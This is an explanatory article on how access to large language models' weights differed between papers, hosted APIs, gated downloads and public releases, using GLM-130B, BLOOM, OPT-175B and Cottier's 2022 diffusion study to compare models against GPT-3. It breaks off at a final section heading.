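# Open-weight access to frontier language models: why GLM-130B and similar models sat between published and downloadable

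## What is the difference between publishing a model and releasing its weights?

Open-weight access to a language model means that anyone can download its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and run it on their own machines. Developers of the strongest models have mostly kept the weights to themselves, while publishing papers about the models or letting people use them over the internet. In 2022 and 2023, several developers instead gave the weights to people who applied through a form and were approved. Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI (now Z.ai) released GLM-130B this way in 2022. Anyone could read how they had built it, but only approved applicants could get the weights.

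### Parameters, weights and GPT-3

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a passage, calculates how likely each possible next word or word-piece is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. The numbers the program multiplies by and adds are its parameters. Training adjusts them in many small steps until the program predicts a large body of text well. Strictly, the weights are only the multipliers, but people in the field use the word for all the learned numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, uses this broad sense, defining weights as the numerical parameters that capture what a model has learned.

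A paper describes how to make a model, while the weights are the model itself, ready to run for anyone with large enough hardware. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier "dense" model (one that uses all its parameters for every word). Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. The paper also gives many details of the design, including the number of layers (96) and their width (12,288), and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts the training text at 570 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues did not release the weights, which would fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A reader who wanted a comparable set had to gather the text, rent the computers and repeat the training.

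GPT-3 also made the weights less necessary for many users. Until then, people usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights by training it further, typically on thousands of new examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the weights alone and put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the text that the model was to continue. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with several. A customer who could only send text could therefore still adapt the model, and OpenAI could sell access to it without releasing the weights. In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened an application programming interface (API), which let a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the continuation. Customers had to request access. In September OpenAI made one exception to this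 API-only policy by licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, and in 2020 it included GPT-3. It moves quickly. OpenAI currently plans to shut down GPT-5, its August 2025 model, on 11 December 2026, and directs users to GPT-6.1 Sol. An open-weight model can therefore be far better than GPT-3 and still trail the frontier. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising MIT Technology Review, the eight highest-ranked models on one independent leaderboard in October 2026 were all closed, with open models a few months behind.

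### Five degrees of access

Several authors have arranged the ways of releasing a model on a scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of risks from general-purpose AI, lists seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose weights, data and code are released without restrictions. None of the seven covers weights that a developer sends only to approved applicants. The scale below adds that level and merges some others.

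| Degree of access | Query the model | Fine-tune it | Inspect its internals | Copy it | Pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hosted access | Yes, under the developer's rules | Only if the developer offers it | Not normally | No | No |
| Weights on application | Yes, once approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually forbidden, hard to prevent |
| Downloadable, restrictive licence | Yes | Yes, within the licence | Yes | Yes | On the licence's conditions |
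| Downloadable, permissive licence | Yes | Yes, for any purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DeepMind, a Google company, published papers about its large language models Gopher and Chinchilla but did not release the models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, classes Gopher as fully closed, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives Chinchilla as an example of a model kept completely private. Outsiders could only read about them. A paper makes a model easier to imitate if it includes training code and exact settings, but Solaiman observes that developers may withhold these out of concern about competition, intellectual property and misuse.

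With hosted access, the developer runs the model and outsiders send it text through a website or an API. Some developers also fine-tune models for customers, but the altered weights stay on the developer's machines, and the developer decides whether to keep offering the service. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

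Anyone who has the weights file can fine-tune the model on any data, including data too sensitive to send to another company, and can examine the intermediate calculations, which an API normally hides. They can also quantize the model, storing each weight in fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer sees none of this, because the model runs on computers the user owns or rents and by default sends no information back. These abilities are the same in the last three rows of the table, which differ in who gets the file and what the holder has agreed to.

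The remaining limits are practical. A file of hundreds of gigabytes is of little use on a home computer, and Solaiman counts the cost of the necessary hardware as a separate barrier to access.

### Who may have the file, and what may they do with it?

Most discussion of "open" models conflates who may obtain the file with what the licence permits its holder to do. Kapoor and colleagues separate the two, distinguishing restrictions on users from restrictions on use for each part of a release, whether weights, data or code.

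BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released BLOOM's weights, data and code in 2022 for anyone to download, but under a licence that rules out certain uses. Meta's Llama models also combine public weights with restrictive terms. Giving wide rights to a few recipients is rarer. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft came near this, with a single licensee that could build commercial products. Restricting access is harder with many recipients, because if the licence lets them redistribute the weights, any of them can lawfully make them public. Selective release therefore tends to come with a restrictive licence, and GLM-130B had both an application form and non-commercial terms.

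An application form by itself reveals little about what applicants will receive or whether anyone will review their requests. Solaiman treats "gating", the selection of who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to hosted access or to downloads. Successful applicants to OpenAI's gated API in 2020 received a login, while successful applicants for GLM-130B received the model's weights. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, a developer can require people to request access. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes automatic approval as the default, so anyone who shares their contact details gets the file. The developer chooses who gets access only under manual approval. The developer can also reject a user later, which blocks further downloads but doesn't remove the user's existing copy.

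### The dispute over "open source"

Many developers and journalists call any downloadable model "open source". The term comes from software, where it means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program, and that the program comes with its source code, the text programmers write and edit. Weights do not fit this definition well, because someone who has them can run and fine-tune the model but cannot tell from them what text it learned from or how the developer filtered that text. Weights are more like a finished program than source code, although they are fairly easy to modify, unlike most finished programs.

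The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the same freedoms as the software definition, including use for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", so a model whose weights are available only by application does not qualify. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

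The definition does not require developers to release all their training data, and advocates of openness disagreed about this. Some argued that nobody can reproduce a model or check it for security flaws without every training text. The Open Source Initiative replied in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Developers may be allowed to train on medical records, for example, but not to republish them, and copyright law often has the same effect. The reply is persuasive about what developers can lawfully share, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about checking, since a description of a dataset cannot show whether a particular test question was in it. Kapoor and colleagues give this example, noting that outsiders without access to the data have trouble telling whether a good test score reflects ability or memory.

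When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. Llama 2 and Mixtral failed. The French company Mistral had released Mixtral's weights under a standard permissive licence, but the model failed because of what was missing from the release, so even a model in the last row of the table above can fail to qualify as open source. "Open-weight" is the more exact name for such models, and the *International AI Safety Report* prefers it for most public releases. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

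### Structured access, and what a developer can take back

*Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) makes the most developed case for keeping weights with the developer. Structured access means letting people use a model while the developer controls how they use it, and GPT-3's API was an early example. Shevlane begins from the fact that a model is both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which writes essays or sorts messages. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard lets its holder into only certain rooms of a building.

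Control over a model has two parts. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Use controls do little without these other controls. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, but a user with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

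Shevlane thinks that releasing most of a model and holding back the dangerous part fails when the technology is both useful and harmful, because no amount of information is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

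Sharing information also weakens a developer's control because recipients can pass it on and the developer cannot take it back. In 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, its own hosted service, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented criminal allegations against her. But developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of other applications, according to *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from the senator's office, and those applications went on working. When OpenAI chose an API over a public release in 2020, one of its three stated reasons was that it could respond to misuse by cutting people off. The other two were income and the difficulty most users would have in running such large models.

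The same power also affects users who have done nothing wrong. In its 2023 notice *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI announced that it would remove the original GPT-3 models from the API on 4 January 2024, and that customers who had fine-tuned them would have to fine-tune replacements. A researcher who published results on the 2020 model can no longer rerun the experiments through the API, while anyone who kept a copy of BLOOM can still run experiments on it.

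Shevlane gives two answers to the related objection that structured access concentrates power in the developers' hands. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, but this relies on institutions that Shevlane was only proposing. The second is that a public download gives each user only the freedom to use the model, with no say over how others use it. This is correct, but it omits that a user with a copy does not need the developer's continuing consent.

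Releasing weights only to approved applicants fits this scheme poorly. Shevlane lists distribution to a select group among the possible controls on software that runs on users' own hardware, but rates such controls as less secure than their hosted equivalents and notes that the developer cannot monitor what users do. After approving applicants, the developer of a model such as GLM-130B has a signed licence and a list of recipients, but it cannot switch the model off. It learns of a breach only if someone reports it or the weights appear in public.

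## Who had a model at GPT-3's level by the end of 2022, and whose weights could be downloaded?

Ben Cottier, then a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reviewed the candidates for *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* and concluded that there was probably no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download in 2022. If there had been one, GLM-130B's application form would have kept very little from rejected applicants.

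### Cottier's study and the 90% claim

Cottier studied how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to others, a process he calls diffusion. The project took about 500 hours. He wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or emailed about 30 people. About 17 of them had experience developing large language models, and the others worked on AI governance. To find candidate models, he filtered a public database of machine-learning systems and asked a co-founder of EleutherAI, a research collective that had tried to reproduce GPT-3, about other attempts. He also went through a list of Chinese models that two political scientists were compiling. Their review for the Centre for the Governance of AI covers 26 large models developed in China, many more than the handful that became well known in the West.

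Cottier defines a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense model trained to predict text using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The cover sheet of Cottier's database gives a stricter condition, compute "comparable to or greater than GPT-3", and a few models meet the first condition but not the second. Seven of the nine case studies met the definition. The other two, PanGu-alpha from Huawei and GPT-NeoX-20B from EleutherAI, were clearly weaker than GPT-3, and Cottier included them for other reasons.

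Cottier was 90% confident that, on 15 November 2022, no model both was "uncontroversially better than GPT-3" and had weights "immediately available for download by anyone on the internet". He thought GLM-130B came very close, since it was probably better than GPT-3, but people needed approval to download it.

A model that only equalled GPT-3, or beat it on some tasks and lost on others, would not refute Cottier's claim. "GPT-3" here means the original model of May 2020. By 2022 OpenAI was selling improved versions through its API, so a model could pass Cottier's test and still be worse than what OpenAI's customers were using.

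Cottier acknowledges that many of the study's estimates span a factor of ten and that many of its conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard data. He did most of the research between April and August 2022 and mostly did not consider what came out after August, although the 90% claim is dated November. He was also only about 80% confident in his rating of any given model as worse than, similar to or better than GPT-3. This affects the claim less than it might seem to, because a wrong rating matters only if anyone could download the model, and very few models of this size were available that way.

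### Estimating training compute

Cottier uses compute as a rough stand-in for ability, partly because it can be worked out from figures that developers usually publish. For a dense model the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, because the program multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

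GLM-130B has 130 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 400 billion tokens:

6 × 130 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.12 × 10²³ operations

GPT-3 saw about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

GLM-130B is about a quarter smaller than GPT-3 but read a third more text, and the two differences almost cancel out.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model reached GPT-3's level. PanGu-alpha has 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but Huawei trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP, half of Cottier's threshold.

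Compute is a better guide, but two models trained with the same compute can still differ a good deal in ability. One reason is that developers can divide the compute badly between model size and training text. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, Chinchilla took only about a sixth more compute, yet it is clearly the better model, because Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Cottier estimates that a developer who followed Chinchilla's proportions could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. GPT-3 was therefore inefficient by the standards of 2022, and a later model trained with the same compute could be better.

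The choice of training text matters too. Training BLOOM took roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations, about a quarter more than GPT-3. But only 30% of its training text was in English, compared with 93% for GPT-3, so it had much less English to learn from.

Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra training, by fine-tuning it on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) gave 30 models the same English-language tests. The most accurate was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned this way. A 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, trained similarly, came third, just behind a model ten times its size that was trained only to predict text. The formula barely reflects these gains because the extra training adds little to the total.

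### Why Wu Dao 2.0 is not in the comparison

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a sparse model with 1.75 trillion parameters. In a sparse model, many of the parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing program sends each token to only a few of them. Because Wu Dao 2.0 uses only some of its parameters for each token, it is misleading to call it ten times the size of GPT-3, as many reports did.

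The formula above therefore has to use the number of parameters active for each token instead of the total. A hypothetical model with 1.75 trillion parameters that used 1% of them for each token would use 17.5 billion per token, a tenth as many as GPT-3. The total mostly indicates how much memory the model takes up.

Cottier's definition leaves out sparse models for this reason, but the 90% claim is that no model of any kind met both conditions. A sparse model with public weights that was plainly better than GPT-3 could have refuted that claim.

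### The large models of 2020 to 2022

The table lists fourteen dense models by date of publication. The access column uses the scale from the previous section and shows each model's status in November 2022.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Level against GPT-3 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175bn | The yardstick | Hosted |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 200bn | Worse | Paper only at this size |
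| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204bn | Unclear, built for Korean | Hosted |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178bn | Similar | Hosted |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245bn | Unclear, built for Chinese | Hosted |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530bn | Better | Hosted, for selected researchers |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280bn | Better | Paper only |
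| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | December 2021 | 260bn | Unclear, built for Chinese | Hosted at most |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70bn | Better | Paper only |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540bn | Better | Paper only |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175bn | Close on benchmarks, worse in use | Weights on application |
| YaLM-100B | Yandex | June 2022 | 100bn | Worse in English | Downloadable, permissive licence |
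| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176bn | Worse in English | Downloadable, restrictive licence |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | August 2022 | 130bn | Probably better | Weights on application |

Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were clearly better than GPT-3, but their developers did not release the weights. Anyone could download YaLM-100B and BLOOM, but neither was better than GPT-3. So no model in the table was both better and downloadable, though GLM-130B came closest. HyperCLOVA, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan are rated "unclear", which does not affect this conclusion because they had no public weights either.

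Most of the developers in the table are large technology companies or partnerships that include one. Cottier was 85% confident that every comparable model publicly produced in the two years after GPT-3's publication involved a well-funded AI company.

A list of published models can also lag behind what developers have. DeepMind had produced Gopher by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but did not describe it publicly for another year. Other companies may have had similar models that they never announced. Those companies would count as having a model at GPT-3's level, but the public could not have downloaded their models.

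According to Cottier, the public still could not download a model clearly better than GPT-3 in November 2022, two and a half years after its release. Epoch AI has since estimated that open-weight models lag the most capable models by three months on average.

### BLOOM

BLOOM is the obvious candidate for a counterexample. It is slightly larger than GPT-3 and took more compute to train, and anyone with 329 gigabytes of storage could download its weights without requesting access.

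By Cottier's rules, BLOOM came close to equalling GPT-3. He treated a model as equally good if its average score was no more than about two percentage points lower. OPT-175B, which Meta built as a copy of GPT-3, only just met this standard, and his best guess was that BLOOM trailed GPT-3 by a similar margin. The claim that no downloadable model was better than GPT-3 still holds, but BLOOM would have cast serious doubt on a claim that none was as good.

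In practice, BLOOM was probably further behind than that. Readers of the study objected that people who had used OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3, regardless of its benchmark scores. In January 2023, Cottier added a note accepting that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. In tests by Liang and colleagues, BLOOM finished near the bottom of the ten most accurate models. On one question-answering test, changing the wording around the questions cut its accuracy from about 60% to 8.5%.

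These tests were all in English, which limits what they show about BLOOM, because 70% of its training text was not English. BLOOM may well have been better than GPT-3 in some of its other languages, in which case a developer who needed one of them could have downloaded an improvement on GPT-3. This does not make BLOOM "uncontroversially better", but the gap shown by the empty cell in the table was largest for users of English.

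### YaLM-100B

Yandex, the Russian technology company, released YaLM-100B in June 2022, a month after Meta announced OPT-175B. Its licence was more permissive than BLOOM's and allowed commercial as well as research use. According to Silicon Republic's *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model*, Yandex called it the largest GPT-like network freely available for English.

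YaLM-100B almost certainly counts as GPT-3-like, judging by the hardware used to train it. According to its model card, Yandex trained it for 65 days on 800 A100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the whole cluster could have performed at most 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. Training runs reach only part of the maximum, but Yandex needed just 7% of it to meet Cottier's threshold of 10²³ operations. OpenAI reached about 21% of its own hardware's maximum when it trained GPT-3 on older chips.

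Cottier called YaLM-100B a possible exception to his view that no GPT-3-like model was widely downloadable before July 2022. He guessed that it was worse than GPT-3 because it had only 100 billion parameters. This is a weak argument, since Chinchilla beat GPT-3 with 70 billion, but the guess was right, at least for English. When Liang and colleagues compared models in pairs on each test, YaLM-100B was the more accurate one less than a quarter of the time. It was the only model they tested with more than 50 billion parameters that missed the top ten. They suggest this may be because much of its training text was Russian. As with BLOOM, English tests don't show how good it was in the language its developer cared about most.

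### Smaller and more specialised models

The claim covers every kind of model, so a counterexample need not be a large text-predictor. BigScience trained T0++, another of its downloadable models, specifically to follow written instructions. T0++ has just 11 billion parameters, but Liang and colleagues found it among the three most accurate models on at least one question-answering test, ahead of many far larger ones. It did not make the top ten overall. Someone who needed a model only for that kind of question might reasonably have preferred it to GPT-3.

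Galactica, which Meta released in the same week as the date on Cottier's claim, is harder to classify. It has 120 billion parameters, and anyone could download it. Meta trained it almost entirely on scientific papers and reference material, so it could outperform GPT-3 on technical questions without being a better general-purpose model.

Both models show why the word "uncontroversially" is needed. In November 2022, a user with a narrow task could sometimes download a model that did it better than GPT-3, but nobody could download one that was better across the full range of tasks.

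### Conflicting labels for GLM-130B

The 90% claim depends on how people could access GLM-130B, and Cottier's study is inconsistent about this. In the passage that contains the claim, he writes that downloading the weights required approval. In the study's longer summary, he lists BLOOM and GLM-130B together as "publicly available for anyone to download". The summary describes the position up to September 2022 and may be left over from an earlier draft, since the passage with the claim has a later date and mentions the approval step.

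Liang and colleagues also label GLM-130B "open", which they define as having full weights available for download. They give OPT-175B the same label, although Meta too required an application. Their categories separate models people could run themselves from models available only through an API or by arrangement with the owner, with no category for weights released on application. Without OPT-175B and GLM-130B, their ten "open" models become eight, and only two of these, BLOOM and Meta's smaller OPT-66B, were among the ten most accurate. Their figures for the gap between open and other models therefore understate the gap for anyone who could not get an application approved.

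If the longer summary were right and GLM-130B had needed no approval, the claim would have depended entirely on whether a model that was "probably better" than GPT-3 was also "uncontroversially" better.

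## Was GLM-130B better than GPT-3?

GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3 on average, but not "uncontroversially" better, so it would have been a doubtful counterexample to Cottier's claim even without an application form. It did better on tasks given without worked examples, and almost certainly did better in Chinese. When users supplied examples in English, the two models performed about equally well.

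### Filling in blanks

GPT-3 processes text strictly from left to right. It represents each token in context as a set of numbers that depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "the bank was steep and muddy", the numbers for "bank" cannot reflect "steep", so the model has to combine the two words later in the sentence.

GLM-130B uses context on both sides of each token in the user's text, so every token can affect how the model represents every other, although the model still writes its answer one token at a time. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes training this ability by cutting stretches out of a text and having the model restore them from what remained. In 30% of the training sequences, the researchers cut short stretches, averaging three tokens, until about 15% of the text was gone. In the other 70%, they cut everything after a random point, which is close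 to GPT-3's task of continuing a text.

Using the text on both sides of a word should help most when the answer depends on a passage in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues tested this by making the finished model read from left to right only. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, its score fell to about GPT-3's level. On a test of turning a list of facts into sentences, its score for overlap with human-written versions fell from 38.5 to 25.3, below GPT-3's 29.9. These drops probably exaggerate the benefit of using both sides, since the model had not been trained to read prompts from left to right only.

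### Instruction-style tasks in the training text

Zeng and colleagues also devoted 5% of the training tokens, about 20 billion, to tasks written as instructions. The tasks came from 74 existing datasets and included answering questions, summarising articles and judging whether a review is favourable. The original GPT-3's training included nothing similar.

Training on instructions mainly helps with zero-shot use, where the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Worked examples show it what kind of continuation the user wants. A model trained on thousands of instructions needs these examples less.

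The practice also makes some tests unfair. Several of the 74 datasets tested natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, another dataset of this type that was not among the 74, GLM-130B scored 85.7%. OPT-175B scored 36.0% and BLOOM 35.5%, barely better than guessing among three answers. Zeng and colleagues published these figures with a disclaimer and left natural language inference out of their main English comparisons.

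Zeng and colleagues also accidentally trained GLM-130B on datasets that BigScience had set aside for testing T0, its instruction-trained model. They had meant to exclude these datasets but included them until about step 23,000, roughly halfway through training, so several standard tests were no longer suitable for measuring GLM-130B's zero-shot ability.

Experiments on a smaller model with 10 billion parameters separated the effect of two-way context and blank-filling from that of the instruction-style tasks. Two-way context and blank-filling accounted for 73% of the improvement on LAMBADA and 90% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The instruction-style tasks mattered more for tests such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and they lowered the score on a few tests.

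### The developers' results in English

Zeng and colleagues tested GLM-130B themselves and took most of GPT-3's scores from earlier publications.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | GLM-130B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (% correct) | 0 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 5 | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| The Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | None | 0.634 | 0.742 |
| BIG-bench-lite (normalised score) | 0 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
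| BIG-bench-lite (normalised score) | 1 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| BIG-bench-lite (normalised score) | 3 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Winogender (% correct) | 0 | 79.7 | 64.2 |
| Winograd273 (% correct) | 0 | 84.3 | 88.3 |

The size of GLM-130B's lead over GPT-3 on LAMBADA is slightly uncertain. Zeng and colleagues put it at 5.0 points in their text, as does the English project page, Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B*. The paper's table implies 4.0 points, which is also the figure on AMiner's *GLM-130B*, a Chinese page that predates the paper and labels the results as intermediate. The lead applies only to zero-shot use. Brown and colleagues had reported 86.4% for GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt, well above GLM-130B's score without them.

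**MMLU.** This exam has 57 subjects, from school level to professional level, and four possible answers to each question. GLM-130B's lead of 0.9 points is small enough to be chance. With about 14,000 questions, and treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.448 × 0.552 / 14,000 + 0.439 × 0.561 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0059, or 0.59 percentage points

The lead is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in eight. Both models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, and a question-by-question comparison could give a more precise answer.

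Differences between testers matter more than this sampling error. OpenCodePapers' *Multi-task Language Understanding on MMLU*, a web page that collects published scores, lists 39.7% for GPT-3 from a later paper, four points below the figure Zeng and colleagues used. It lists 39.1% for BLOOM, while Zeng and colleagues' paper implies about 32%. GLM-130B was ahead of GPT-3 by one point or by five, depending on whose GPT-3 score one uses.

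The Pile is a large collection of English text from many sources. A model's score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using its predictions, so lower is better. GLM-130B had an advantage because its developers had trained it on the Pile's training portion, which comes from the same sources as the test portion, while OpenAI had trained GPT-3 mostly on web pages and books. GLM-130B needed about half as many bits as GPT-3 on computer code and was also far ahead on mathematics exercises. GPT-3 was better on five of the 18 parts, including general web pages (0.698 against 0.771). GLM-130B's overall lead therefore reflects the difference in training data more than a difference in general ability.

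BIG-bench-lite is a set of 24 varied tasks, scored so that guessing earns roughly zero. With no examples in the prompt, GLM-130B's average was three times GPT-3's, but almost half of the lead came from one task, judging whether a short quotation supports a claim. GLM-130B scored 71.9 on that task and GPT-3 scored −31.6. The task closely resembles natural language inference, which Zeng and colleagues had elsewhere ruled out as a fair zero-shot test. With three examples, GLM-130B was ahead on 12 tasks and GPT-3 on 10, with two ties.

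Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why examples helped GLM-130B so little. Two-way context may already have brought its zero-shot score close to the limit for a model of its size. The instruction-style tasks also contained no worked examples, so it was trained to follow instructions but not to learn from examples in a prompt.

GPT-3 was also better at recalling facts. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-3 answered 14.6% of questions correctly without a reference text, compared with 11.7% for GLM-130B. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to GLM-130B's smaller amount of English training text. About 200 billion of its 400 billion training tokens were English, compared with roughly 280 billion English tokens for GPT-3.

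GLM-130B did slightly better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. One measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite. GLM-130B did so in 65.8% of pairs, GPT-3 in 67.2% and OPT-175B in 69.5%. The test covers stereotypes common in the United States, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have Chinese biases that the test would miss.

### Results in Chinese

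Zeng and colleagues compared GLM-130B with Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which is twice its size, on Chinese tasks. GLM-130B scored higher on all 12 datasets. They reported an average lead of 24.26% on seven datasets from the CLUE collection and 12.75% on five from FewCLUE. On two reading-comprehension datasets, its score was at least 260% higher.

The GLM-130B paper treats all the Chinese datasets as fair to use because the 74 instruction datasets included no Chinese tasks. But the model could apply a skill learned in one language to the other. The 74 included English reading-comprehension datasets in which the answer is a phrase from a passage, much like the two Chinese datasets where the gap was largest. The comparison still shows that GLM-130B was more useful for these tasks, but it doesn't show that two-way context was the reason.

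"GLM-130B: An Open Bilingual Pre-trained Model" does not compare the model with GPT-3 in Chinese. But half of GLM-130B's training text was Chinese and GPT-3's was almost all English, so GPT-3 is very unlikely to have been better at Chinese.

### Stanford's tests

The best independent evidence comes from HELM, a set of tests run by Liang and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). CRFM's announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), lists 12 organisations whose models the team tested, and Tsinghua University is the only Chinese one. GLM-130B was still the only Chinese model tested as of March 2023, according to Zhang's Zhipu presentation, *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*.

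HELM ranks models by win rate. It compares each model with every other model on each of 16 main tests, and a model's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which it scores higher. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) likens this to a Borda count, a voting method based on rankings. A narrow win therefore counts as much as a wide one, and a model's win rate depends partly on which other models are included.

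GLM-130B ranked between sixth and eighth of the 30 models for accuracy. Liang and colleagues place it below OPT-175B but above BLOOM. The original GPT-3 was in the same middle group, between fourth and eighth. Zhang, who had an incentive to present GLM-130B favorably, described it only as "Close to / Match GPT-3 in Accuracy". He claimed it ranked first among models of about 100 billion parameters for robustness and calibration. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when the input contains changes such as typing errors, and calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

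The test conditions both helped and hurt GLM-130B. At least five of HELM's 16 main tests use datasets that were among the 74 in GLM-130B's training. One is IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model must classify as favourable or unfavourable. GLM-130B scored 95.5%, the highest accuracy of all 30 models. When Liang and colleagues tested the models on reviews that people had edited slightly to reverse their meaning, GLM-130B's accuracy fell by almost nine points, one of the largest drops. It had apparently learned to rely partly on features of the reviews other than their meaning.

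On the other hand, Liang and colleagues usually put five worked examples in the prompt, which removed most of GLM-130B's zero-shot advantage. Their standard wording may not have suited GLM-130B either. In a side experiment on four tests, it did best each time with a prompt that began by describing the model as an expert AI assistant. HELM is therefore good evidence that the two models were about level when prompts contained examples, but it provides little evidence of how they compared without them.

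### OPT-175B and BLOOM

OPT-175B was the most accurate open model in HELM, counting models whose weights were available on application. This result is more consistent with Cottier's estimate that OPT-175B scored about two points below GPT-3 on benchmarks than with the users' complaints.

OPT-175B's results depended heavily on how testers asked the question. In the HellaSwag test, a model must choose the most sensible ending for a short passage. OPT-175B scored 79.1% when Liang and colleagues gave it each ending separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. When they listed the endings together, as in an exam, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing. Typing questions into the model was more like the exam format, which may explain much of the difference between users' impressions and the benchmark results.

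Zeng and colleagues found that OPT-175B had no general advantage over GPT-3, but they relied on scores from Meta's paper because Meta had not approved their application for the weights. HELM's ranking is a more reliable comparison of OPT-175B and GLM-130B when prompted with examples, because Liang and colleagues ran both models themselves.

BLOOM was clearly the weakest of the four in English. Zeng and colleagues report that it scored 64.4% on LAMBADA, 12 points below GPT-3. It did better on a few tests, such as detecting abusive online comments, where it was one of only four models in HELM to exceed 60% accuracy, while GPT-3 and OPT-175B were barely better than guessing.

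### Where "probably better" holds

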